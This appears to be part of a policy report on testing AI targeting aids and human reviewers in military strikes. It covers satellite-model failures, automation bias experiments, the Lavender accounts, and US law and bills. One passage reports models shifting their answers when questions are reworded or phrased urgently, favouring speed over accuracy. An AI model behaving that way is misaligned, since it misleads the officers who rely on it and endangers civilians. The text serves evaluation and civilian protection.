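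The ranking of the encoders also changed, so results on clean images were little help in predicting which encoder would do best under heavy degradation. This seems to conflict with *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which found a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, including on FMoW. That correlation may hold for milder or different shifts. A buyer can use clean scores to rule out very weak products, but not to choose between the leading ones.

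This result calls for caution because Lehmann and colleagues used simulated clouds and never adjusted the encoders for each task. Such adjustment often helps, and it improved every model in *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), which tests the recognition of infrastructure in satellite images from around the world. Even then, the best model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was only 0.579 out of 1 when every category counted equally. The score was 0.627 when common categories counted for more, which suggests the model did worse on rare ones.

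Models that answer questions about images in words have problems too. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on satellite images. On questions about degraded images, nine of the ten general-purpose models scored between 40 and 48 percent, and the tenth scored 36. Most scored below 40 percent at recognising the seasons. Scores for matching an ordinary image to a radar image of the same place ranged from 18 to 73 percent. Radar works through cloud, so an aid may have to rely on it when ordinary images fail.

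The tested models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind the best available now, so these scores don't show the limits of current models. The main results also omit scores for the same questions on clean images, so they can't show how much of the difficulty came from the degradation.

Fu and colleagues also tested models without the images. Many of the models built for satellite images did almost as well from the text alone. Such a model could look robust to cloud because it was barely using the image. An evaluator should therefore end every degradation test with a blank image. If the aid still gives a firm answer, its steady scores on the degraded images are not evidence of robustness.

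Text inputs need the same kind of testing. *RemoteShield* (2026) reviews research in which models changed their answers when someone reworded a question without changing its meaning. In another of Kwik's invented cases, the testers had never written to a language model while under pressure. When officers under pressure phrase their requests urgently, the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. Testers can give the aid the same case in calm and urgent wording, or with a good and a poor translation of an intercepted message, and count how often its assessment changes.

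Some newer designs perform better in unfamiliar places. *OVerSeeC* (2026) describes software that plans routes from satellite images and accepts descriptions in ordinary language instead of a fixed list of categories. In regions that looked unlike the competing systems' training data, those systems failed to detect even familiar kinds of terrain, and the software produced better routes. Recognising a road is much easier than judging whether a building is military, but the result is a reason to test each new design instead of assuming it will fail like the older ones.

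### Ageing the target file

Old records need a separate test, because the picture can be clear while the label is wrong. The evaluator collects sites with a known history, including some that have changed use and some that haven't. For each site, the evaluator gives the aid the same recent image and reports every time and changes only the target file, using the version from one, five or ten years earlier.

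The evaluator measures how often the aid still classifies a converted building as military, and how often it wrongly flags the label of a building that hasn't changed. Running each old file with a false recent date also helps, because if the answers stay the same, the aid isn't using the file's age.

Suppose 90 of 100 ten-year-old building files are still accurate. An aid that repeats the old label will be right 90 percent of the time and wrong about every building that has changed. The changed buildings are the ones that matter here, so evaluators should report a separate score for former military sites that now hold schools or clinics.

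The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope an automated check against public services such as Google Maps would catch outdated records. An evaluator can run the test with and without that check. The test set should include places that public maps cover poorly, because an aid could treat a clinic's absence from a map as evidence that there is no clinic.

### What detecting unfamiliar input can add

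Another safeguard is software that warns when an input is unlike the training data. In the simplest version, the aid gives no answer when its confidence is low, but this fails when the aid is wrong and reports high confidence. Under the heaviest cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, the models would still have answered almost every time, though they were right only 15 percent of the time.

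Other detectors use more than the final confidence score. Lehmann and colleagues describe TARDIS, which detects unfamiliar satellite images using a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Its developers tested it on 17 kinds of shift. SHRUG-FM combines signs of unfamiliar geography and unusual internal activity with the model's uncertainty. Its developers used it in mapping floods, landslides and burned land.

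Such a detector might have caught the Air Force's new sensor angle or the snow in Ukraine. It probably wouldn't have caught the error in Kabul, where white Corollas were very familiar. It also might not notice that an ordinary-shaped building had become a school. The input can still look normal when the meaning of a familiar sight has changed, and an enemy trying to deceive the system will try to look familiar.

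In the second invented town, suppose a detector removes half of the 990 wrong marks and 20 of the 90 correct ones. That leaves 70 targets and 495 civilians, so about 12 percent of the remaining marks are correct. This is better than 8 percent but below the original 15.

Declining to answer can even make results worse for some groups. *WILDS* cites research suggesting that this can happen with software that moderates online comments. Suppose an aid classifies 60 of 100 displaced civilians correctly. If it declines to assess 30 of those 60 and five of the other 40, it is right about 30 of the remaining 65, or 46 percent. The evaluator should therefore count how many errors and correct answers the detector removes in each group. The held-out conflict must also stay out of the data used to tune the detector, or the test will overstate how reliable its warnings are.

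A detector could also flag nearly everything in a new country. That would be a correct warning about the country, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which marks to check first.

### The war that is not in the records

All of these tests use conditions that someone has already recorded or imagined. Leaving out Somalia shows how an aid built on other past wars would have done there, but the next war may differ more. Suppose an evaluator has tested the aid on five conflicts, leaving out each in turn. Even if the next war resembles them as much as they resemble one another, there is a one in six chance it will be the hardest of the six for the aid. The chance is higher if an enemy has studied the aid or if the war takes place somewhere quite unlike the others.

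The evaluator can reduce the gap with local material collected before the fighting. People who know the region can film farm work, weddings and school runs, and label old buildings by their present use. Footage of families leaving ahead of a hurricane might partly stand in for families fleeing a war, though hurricane evacuees aren't trying to avoid being seen from the air. Kwik argues that testing beforehand cannot find every failure, because battlefield conditions can combine in too many ways.

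Test results should therefore come with a list of the conditions they cover. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an aid, and withdraw it when changes on the ground would affect its performance. A commander could use the list to allow a detector in clear weather over desert, for example, but not over snow. Such a rule will be hardest to follow at the start of a war, when local data is scarcest and the pressure to find targets may be greatest. US staff could retrain Maven after the invasion of Ukraine had begun, but the school in Minab was hit on the first day of fighting there.

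## Testing the human reviewer together with the system

Most of the tests so far score only the aid's output, but a person normally has to approve a target before it is attacked. In March 2026, during the war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote in a post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Both statements can be true even if the reviewer catches very few wrong recommendations.

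### How many errors a second check removes

Suppose an aid wrongly marks 5 percent of civilians as targets, and a reviewer who judges each case independently approves a fifth of those marks. After the review, 1 percent of civilians are still wrongly marked (0.05 × 0.2), or 99 of the 9,900 civilians in the invented town. If the aid's advice leads the reviewer to approve 70 percent of the wrong marks, 3.5 percent of civilians are still wrongly marked, or about 347 people. Testing the aid alone would not reveal this difference, because the aid is the same in both cases.

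The aid and the reviewer can make the same mistakes even when the reviewer never sees the aid's advice. The civilians an aid marks tend to be the ones who look most like targets. A reviewer who would clear nearly all of the town's residents might approve half of this group as targets, because the same white sacks or outdated label misled them too. That would leave 2.5 percent wrongly marked, even though nobody trusted the aid too much. Hiding the advice from the reviewer wouldn't help, but giving them different evidence might.

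The test should also measure how many correct marks the reviewer passes. The aid marks 90 of the town's 100 targets along with 495 civilians, so 15 percent of its marks are correct. If a reviewer passes 80 percent of those targets and 20 percent of those civilians, 72 targets and 99 civilians remain, and 42 percent of the remaining marks are correct. If a reviewer passes 70 percent of both, 63 targets and about 347 civilians remain, and still only 15 percent are correct. A supervisor who saw in the log that this second reviewer refused 30 percent of the marks might take that for diligence, but refusing 30 percent at random would have given the same result.

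### Why reviewers err in both directions

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice despite other available evidence against it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes the first by approving a strike on a school because an aid recommended it, and the second by skipping a check because the aid raised no alarm. The job itself is part of the cause. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at.

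People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own mistaken judgement. By contrast, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles, which killed three people in 2003, partly to faulty automated identification and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

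A reviewer's distrust of machines protects civilians when the aid wrongly recommends an attack, but endangers them when it correctly warns against one. Confirmation bias can reinforce either the aid's error or the reviewer's, because reviewers tend to defend whichever judgment came first.

The same person can be prone both to following an aid when it is wrong and to rejecting it when it is right. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with a fictitious AI aid that was right 86 percent of the time. The students were the most likely to make both errors. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports the same pattern in face-matching experiments. People did better with an accurate algorithm than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone, because they overturned its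 correct decisions and missed its errors.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how easily advice changes a judgement about who is a civilian. In one experiment, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a wall. In the other, 423 adults in the United States took part online.

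Participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for 650 milliseconds each. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

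Although the robot had told both groups that it could be wrong, the students changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time when it disagreed, and the online group 67.3 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing.

Changing one's mind made some sense for participants who believed the robot was more accurate than they were. Suppose a person is right 65 percent of the time and believes that the adviser is right 80 percent of the time. If that belief is correct and their errors are independent, the adviser is right and the person wrong in 28 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.35), and the reverse is true in 13 percent (0.2 × 0.65). The adviser would then be right in about two out of three disagreements. The online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, but they were mistaken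 to believe this without evidence. An analyst who rarely finds out whether a past target was correct could make the same mistake.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to real targeting. The task tested memory for a symbol, and participants couldn't check anything, whereas an analyst can often replay a video or open another file. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't try to model military procedures. Participants were also less likely to change their answer if they had first chosen "civilian", so the averages probably overstate how often advice changed an answer from "civilian" to "enemy", which is the change that matters most here.

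### The same task for the public and for cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes wrong, that the experimenters said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

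After receiving AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with somewhat more and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the advice's influence rather than automation bias.

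The practice scores in Horowitz and Kahn's study cast doubt on their argument that the public can stand in for military staff because there is no reason to expect the two groups to perform this task differently. On clear images with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, so their behaviour reveals little about how skilled analysts would act.

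Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets scored 77 percent during practice, and the civilians 52 percent. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the scored trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These shares are low partly because they include trials with correct advice. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and differences such as practice scores are adjusted for, the estimates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians.

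The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This is sensible if the tests were good, but a certificate from a weak test could make reviewers less careful.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 44 to 45 percent of scored trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. The cadets had 516 scored trials, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent is 519), so the scored trials seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

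The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and only those who volunteered took part. The test also covered only errors of commission.

### Serving personnel and other professionals

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) has the most relevant participants so far, 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting aid and used it in two experiments. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high, and explanations of the software's output reduced this aversion. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers writes that participants approved strikes more readily when a human intelligence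 officer supplied the information than when the software did. The researcher also complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

That complaint is fair, and the study is a good reason not to assume that soldiers will do whatever software recommends. But personnel who prefer human sources don't necessarily catch the software's errors. If they approved 75 percent of a set of mistaken strikes on a human officer's word and 60 percent of the same strikes on the software's, they would be averse to the software and still approve most of the mistakes. The aversion also can't help a reviewer who doesn't know that a recommendation came from software.

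Australian Army Research Centre researchers also warn against assuming that people always follow the aid. After realistic simulations in which participants had to make moral decisions, they concluded that people may give an aid's data no weight at all.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with a robot or a human adviser for three months. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. Thirty changed their answer when the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes aren't errors, and the study had no control group that answered repeatedly without advice. But the results suggest that advice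 can sway judgements about acceptable harm as well as about who is a target.

Medicine has better evidence on how trained people respond to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

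The effect isn't always that large. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

Tests with students and online volunteers can therefore show that an effect exists and cheaply identify which screen designs are worth testing further, but they can't establish the error rate for a targeting cell. Trained staff may do better because they know the work and answer for the result, or worse because months of correct recommendations have made them complacent or because a superior wants more targets. Since it is hard to predict even whether they will do better or worse, the people who will use the aid have to take the test.

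### The reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza

The best-known reports of careless review concern Israel's Lavender system. In an excerpt from the investigation that made it public (Longreads, 2024), one source described staff as a "rubber stamp" for the machine. He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was a man. UPI (2024) quotes an officer who told the Guardian that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and review dozens a day. The two men could be the same person, because both accounts come from the same six officers. Meyer (2024) notes in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that all the sources are anonymous and that Fortune couldn't verify their accounts.

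The IDF told the Guardian that analysts must make independent checks and that staff must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. A spokesman quoted by UPI said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target. The officers' accounts describe what they did rather than these rules. An officer can skip the independent analysis and still give the required signature.

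A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reports a wider range of vetting times, from three minutes to five hours per recommendation. According to two people familiar with the work, staff originally needed two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but only one after the war began. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the predictions.

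Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation to conclude that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", which seems too strong. The three-minute minimum and the 20-second figure may not conflict, because they could describe different steps, units or weeks. The Post's sources also confirm the most worrying part of the original account, that staff sometimes checked only whether the target was a man. The evidence supports the claim that review was sometimes perfunctory, but not the claim that it typically took 20 seconds.

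The length of a review matters less than what it can detect. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is male will pass every wrongly marked man, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. This reviewer may have no automation bias. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues say that an order to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants is the organisation's decision, not the operator's bias. A test should therefore use the procedure staff follow in practice, as well as the written one if the two differ.

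The Post also reports that senior commanders received intelligence without being told whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This kept them from distrusting the software or trusting it too much, but also from asking the questions that a machine's error would call for.

### Planting known errors

An evaluator can measure these effects by giving reviewers recommendations that include some deliberate errors. Airports similarly use software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real baggage to see whether security officers notice them (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). They do this during ordinary work, but nobody should plant a false target in a live targeting system, because someone might attack that target. Evaluators should run the test in an exercise, on a network that can't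 pass anything to a real strike list.

The evaluator starts with cases that have defensible answers, such as the Kabul variants, and gives them to people who do the job. This is demanding but possible. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a study in which 38 intensive-care doctors each spent about an hour in a physical simulation.

In one possible test, each reviewer sees 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, without being told the error rate. If errors are too common, reviewers become suspicious and catch more of them than they would at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Some groups should therefore see only four errors in 200, after a long run of correct advice. These groups need more reviewers because fewer errors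 provide less evidence about each one. If a reviewer rejects all 20 planted errors, their true rate of accepting wrong recommendations could still be as high as 14 percent. With four errors, it could be over 50 percent.

The evaluator assigns reviewers at random to one of three groups, all of which see the same cases:

- One group never sees the aid's advice, which shows how often people make the same mistakes from the evidence alone.
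- Another group records a judgement, then sees the advice and records a final judgement.
- The last group sees the advice from the start, as most staff would at work.

The last group is necessary because, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, people who must decide before they see a recommendation rely on it less, although they also like this arrangement less. A test that only asked for judgements first could make the normal way of working look safer than it is.

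The table gives invented results for the group that judged before and after, using 100 wrong and 100 right recommendations to attack.

| Reviewers' decisions | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before seeing the advice | 20 | 75 |
| Approve after seeing it | 70 | 90 |
| Still refuse after seeing it | 30 | 10 |
| Share of first refusals that the advice reversed | 50 of 80 (63%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

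Reviewers accepted the advice in 70 of the 100 decisions where it was wrong. They had already made the same error in 20 of those 70, so the advice changed only 50 decisions. Wrong advice was also about as persuasive as correct advice, which suggests that reviewers weren't checking the advice against the evidence.

The evaluator should report both kinds of percentage, because they measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues' 58 and 67 percent are shares of the cases in which the adviser disagreed. Kahn and colleagues' 8.3 percent seems to be a share of all cases with wrong advice, including those where the cadet was already wrong. This difference in denominator accounts for part of the gap between the two experiments.

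If the aid in the invented town had the same effect on its reviewers, they would approve about 14 more of the 90 correctly marked targets and about 248 more of the 495 wrongly marked civilians. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations would hide how far the added wrong approvals outnumber the added correct ones.

Reviewers also need a way to ask for more information, and the evaluator should count those requests separately from refusals, because holding a correct recommendation until someone confirms it causes some delay, while rejecting it outright may let a real threat go.

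The test should also include correct warnings, like those commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike, and count how often reviewers overrule them. In other cases, the aid should omit a warning it would normally give, to test whether reviewers make errors of omission by missing the problem when the aid doesn't flag it.

Once these counts exist for ordinary conditions, the evaluator can change one condition at a time:

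- Time: reviewers get 20 seconds, three minutes or half an hour for each case. If they do no better with half an hour, the problem probably lies in the evidence or the procedure.
- Workload: they handle ten files in a shift or 100, and some work at the end of a night shift. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired people became more confident in their false alarms.
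- Display: the screen shows or hides the aid's confidence score, the age of the file, and whether the recommendation came from software or a person.

Explanations reduced aversion in the Israeli experiments, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. An explanation is useful if it raises approval of right recommendations more than approval of wrong ones. Showing reviewers alternatives may not be enough to help them catch errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. A form of help called top-2 assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but brought no statistically significant gain where it was wrong.

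The software should also record what reviewers open and for how long. If someone approves a target without looking at the latest image, even a correct approval is weak evidence of careful review. When an approval is wrong, evaluators can use these records to tell whether the reviewer looked and was misled or never looked, which they can't learn from a count of wrong approvals.

Finally, reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that the threat images at airports sometimes look unrealistic, and an officer who spots a fake-looking gun hasn't necessarily become better at finding real ones. After each session, the evaluator can ask reviewers which cases they think were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the cases need more work before anyone relies on the scores. The same people should retake the test with new cases after several months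 of using the aid, because trust that builds over hundreds of correct recommendations won't be present on the first day.

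## Setting requirements for human review

Tests can show that reviewers catch more errors when they have enough time and the right evidence, but in war they will have both only if someone has required it in advance. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already provides a legal basis for such a requirement. It obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and not civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

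### The duty to verify

Most legal writing on this duty and AI concerns the person who approves the target, especially how much time they have and how biased they are. Wolf argues that the duty begins much earlier and applies wherever a mistake could make a civilian a target. Someone decides which groups of people may lawfully be attacked, then chooses how to sort members from non-members and which features to use. Staff or software then do the sorting and find the particular person.

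Wolf gives the example of a factory that staff have carefully confirmed as a military target. To protect the pilots, the commander orders them to attack from so high up that they can't tell the target from similar civilian factories, which wastes the staff's work. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also read the duty broadly, holding that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" as well as direct forces to identify targets properly. On this reading, neglecting a target database, or failing to get the no-strike list to aircrews, can breach the duty before any reviewer sees a file.

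The duty is limited to what is feasible. Lawyers usually define this as what is practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf turns the definition into a comparison, in which a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military cost, such as delay, extra staff, missed targets or danger to troops. Suppose an aid proposes 1,000 people and an extra check would remove half of the wrong proposals. If two in ten proposals are wrong, the check spares 100 civilians, and if one in 100 is wrong, it spares five. The law might then require the check in the first case but not in the second. (Wolf calls these shares rates of false positives, but they are shares of the people marked, not of all civilians.)

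For Wolf, the first possible precaution is therefore to measure how often the aid is wrong. A force that has never done this has little basis for arguing that a further check would hinder its operations too much. Weighing that military disadvantage against the risk to civilians is open to bias, though, because the force that would be hindered does the weighing, usually in secret and in the middle of a war. Officials have less room to adjust the answer if they have already written down how much worse it is to mark a civilian as a target than to miss a real one.

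Wolf also says a reviewer can catch a wrong proposal either by rechecking the data the aid used or by applying another feature that a person can judge. Rechecking the data is often unrealistic when a score combines dozens of weak signs. A reviewer can't easily work out whether a man deserved a score of 83, but might be able to check whether he was at work in a bakery when, according to the file, he was at a meeting.

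### US rules and the people left to apply them

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

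The bigger gap for targeting aids is that the directive covers only weapons. It would apply to a drone that selected the school in Minab by itself, but not to software that put the school on a list for officers to approve.

The Pentagon's rules on civilian harm are broader. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that its August 2022 action plan called for mapping where civilians are in real time and analyzing the risks more closely before an attack. The plan also included measures against cognitive bias, such as red teams that challenge the assumptions behind a target. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the plan told forces to use AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians, and that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to carry out the work.

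In December 2023, Instruction 3000.17 made this standing policy. Myers (2023) described it in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* as marching orders for the entire department. These measures are well suited to the errors in the records. For example, a map of civilian sites could have identified the aid office in Kabul, and a red team might have asked what else a man with bags and passengers could be doing.

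The administration ended the programme in 2025. Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep it, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). About two dozen staff remain, a cut of nearly 90 percent, according to the headline of Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026). The site is minor, but its starting figure is roughly in line with Crootof's figure of 166 hires.

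Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Losing records also affects evaluators, who need them to build tests. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation when an international group on protecting civilians that it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters in September 2026.

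Crootof writes that the policies "were scrapped", whereas Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) states that they remain intact on paper but with far fewer resources. Just Security's version seems closer to the legal position, because Congress required the Pentagon to have a centre for civilian protection, and an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that closing it would take a change in the law. Rose and Allam report that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. But a policy without staff does little to help a reviewer on shift, so any new requirement should specify how many people will do the checking as well as what they must check.

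### What Congress may add

Just Security compares the six bills on military AI that US senators introduced in May and June 2026. Under Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, uncertain or anomalous outputs would go to a person for additional review. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. It would also require tests in realistic settings with civilians present.

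Several of these ideas appear in the annual defence bill for 2027. Section 1647 of the Senate version covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require designs that let a commander or operator "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force". The bill would also require the military to train people to question and override the software. Section 1653 would require a clear, accountable human chain of command.

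Section 1524 of the House version would have the Pentagon rewrite Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. That would bring targeting aids under the directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change".

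None of this was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting. Congress typically votes on a compromise text in December or January, so these provisions could still be changed or dropped.

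Even if all the bills passed, they would leave out much of what determines whether a review works. Just Security finds that the Senate bills don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. An officer who has the power to stop an attack won't use it if they see no reason to. The bills also focus on the final decision to use force, although several of the errors at Tabqa and Minab were in the target file long before that decision.

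Witnesses raised a similar concern on 16 September 2026, when they told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). The commission, a House body, heard from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The witness list included nobody from the Pentagon or the companies that make the software, who know most about how US staff review targets in practice.

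### A requirement for each kind of past error

The five classes of past error suggest requirements more specific than a general right to intervene. All five below would also improve targeting that doesn't use AI.

A second person should record what they see before they learn what the aid or their colleague concluded. In Ramadi, observers mistook a child for a heavy object. Someone who has already read "heavy object", or seen a box on the screen labelled "equipment", will find it harder to see a child. If the same blurred frame could mislead both people, they should look for another angle, as the helicopter crew did when they saw two people digging in a road.

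Requiring a second reviewer to agree takes more staff time and loses some real targets. In the invented town, the first reviewer passed 80 percent of the correctly marked targets and 20 percent of the wrongly marked civilians, leaving 72 targets and 99 civilians. If the second reviewer has the same skill and their errors are independent, about 58 targets and 20 civilians remain. The second review therefore removes 79 civilians and loses 14 targets. It is worth having unless missing a target is more than about five and a half times as bad as wrongly marking a civilian. If the two reviewers always make the same mistakes, the second review doesn't change the result.

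Before anyone approves a target inferred from people's behavior, an analyst should write down the most plausible innocent explanation and what they would expect to see if it were true, then look for it. In Mosul, analysts took men at a gate as a sign of a headquarters. If the building was a family home, more video might have shown women, children or washing. In Kabul, the innocent explanation would have been that a man was driving colleagues around for work. The analyst would then have expected him to drop them off at the end of the day, which he did.

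Writing an alternative explanation takes only a few minutes per file, but analysts can learn to do it without thinking. By the fortieth file, an analyst may be typing "possible civilian use" every time. Giving the task to someone who didn't propose the target would help, as would checking occasionally whether the explanations are specific to the file. A good alternative explanation doesn't prove that the target is civilian, since fighters sometimes imitate ordinary life.

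The screen should show the age and source of every fact, including which statements came from software. Near Raqqa, a task force treated a reflected blast as proof that a truck had carried explosives. A reviewer should be able to see that "secondary explosions" was someone's interpretation of one flash, and that several entries in a file came from the same report.

The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues instead blame the crew for overriding a correct identification. These accounts would lead to opposite remedies, which is a good argument for keeping a record of what the screen showed.

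Most of the cost is in engineering and keeping the databases connected. Intelligence agencies may also object to showing reviewers where a report came from, but the screen could give its date and type without naming an informant. Too much detail can make a display hard to use, and Crootof blames a confusing navigation interface for the 2017 accident on the USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. The people who will use the display should therefore test it first.

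At Tabqa and Minab, officials approved targets on outdated information. A rule could forbid approval of a fixed target unless someone has compared the file with a recent image and searched public sources within, say, the past 30 days. The 30 days should run from the last new evidence, not the last approval, because reviewers had revalidated the Minab file several times without correcting it. This rule would take many analyst hours and use satellite time needed for other work. Most old files will turn out to be accurate, so many rechecks will seem pointless to the people doing them.

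Human review should include a person with authority to stop the strike. At Kunduz, the coordinates led to an empty field and the crew attacked a building that matched the description. When a target's coordinates and description disagree, the crew should have to refer the conflict to a named person who has the no-strike list and didn't request the strike, and hold the attack until that person clears it. Analysts also need a direct line to that person, because those who saw signs of children in Kabul reportedly couldn't reach the operators in time.

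Soldiers could die because of this requirement if a unit under fire has to wait for an answer. Some exception for self-defence is therefore reasonable, with the commander recording the reason. But US troops in Afghanistan often fired in self-defence at people who turned out to be civilians, so a broad exception would exclude many of the cases the rule is meant to cover. The person with this authority also has to be able to use it without damaging their career, which is difficult to guarantee in writing.

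### How many reviewers this takes

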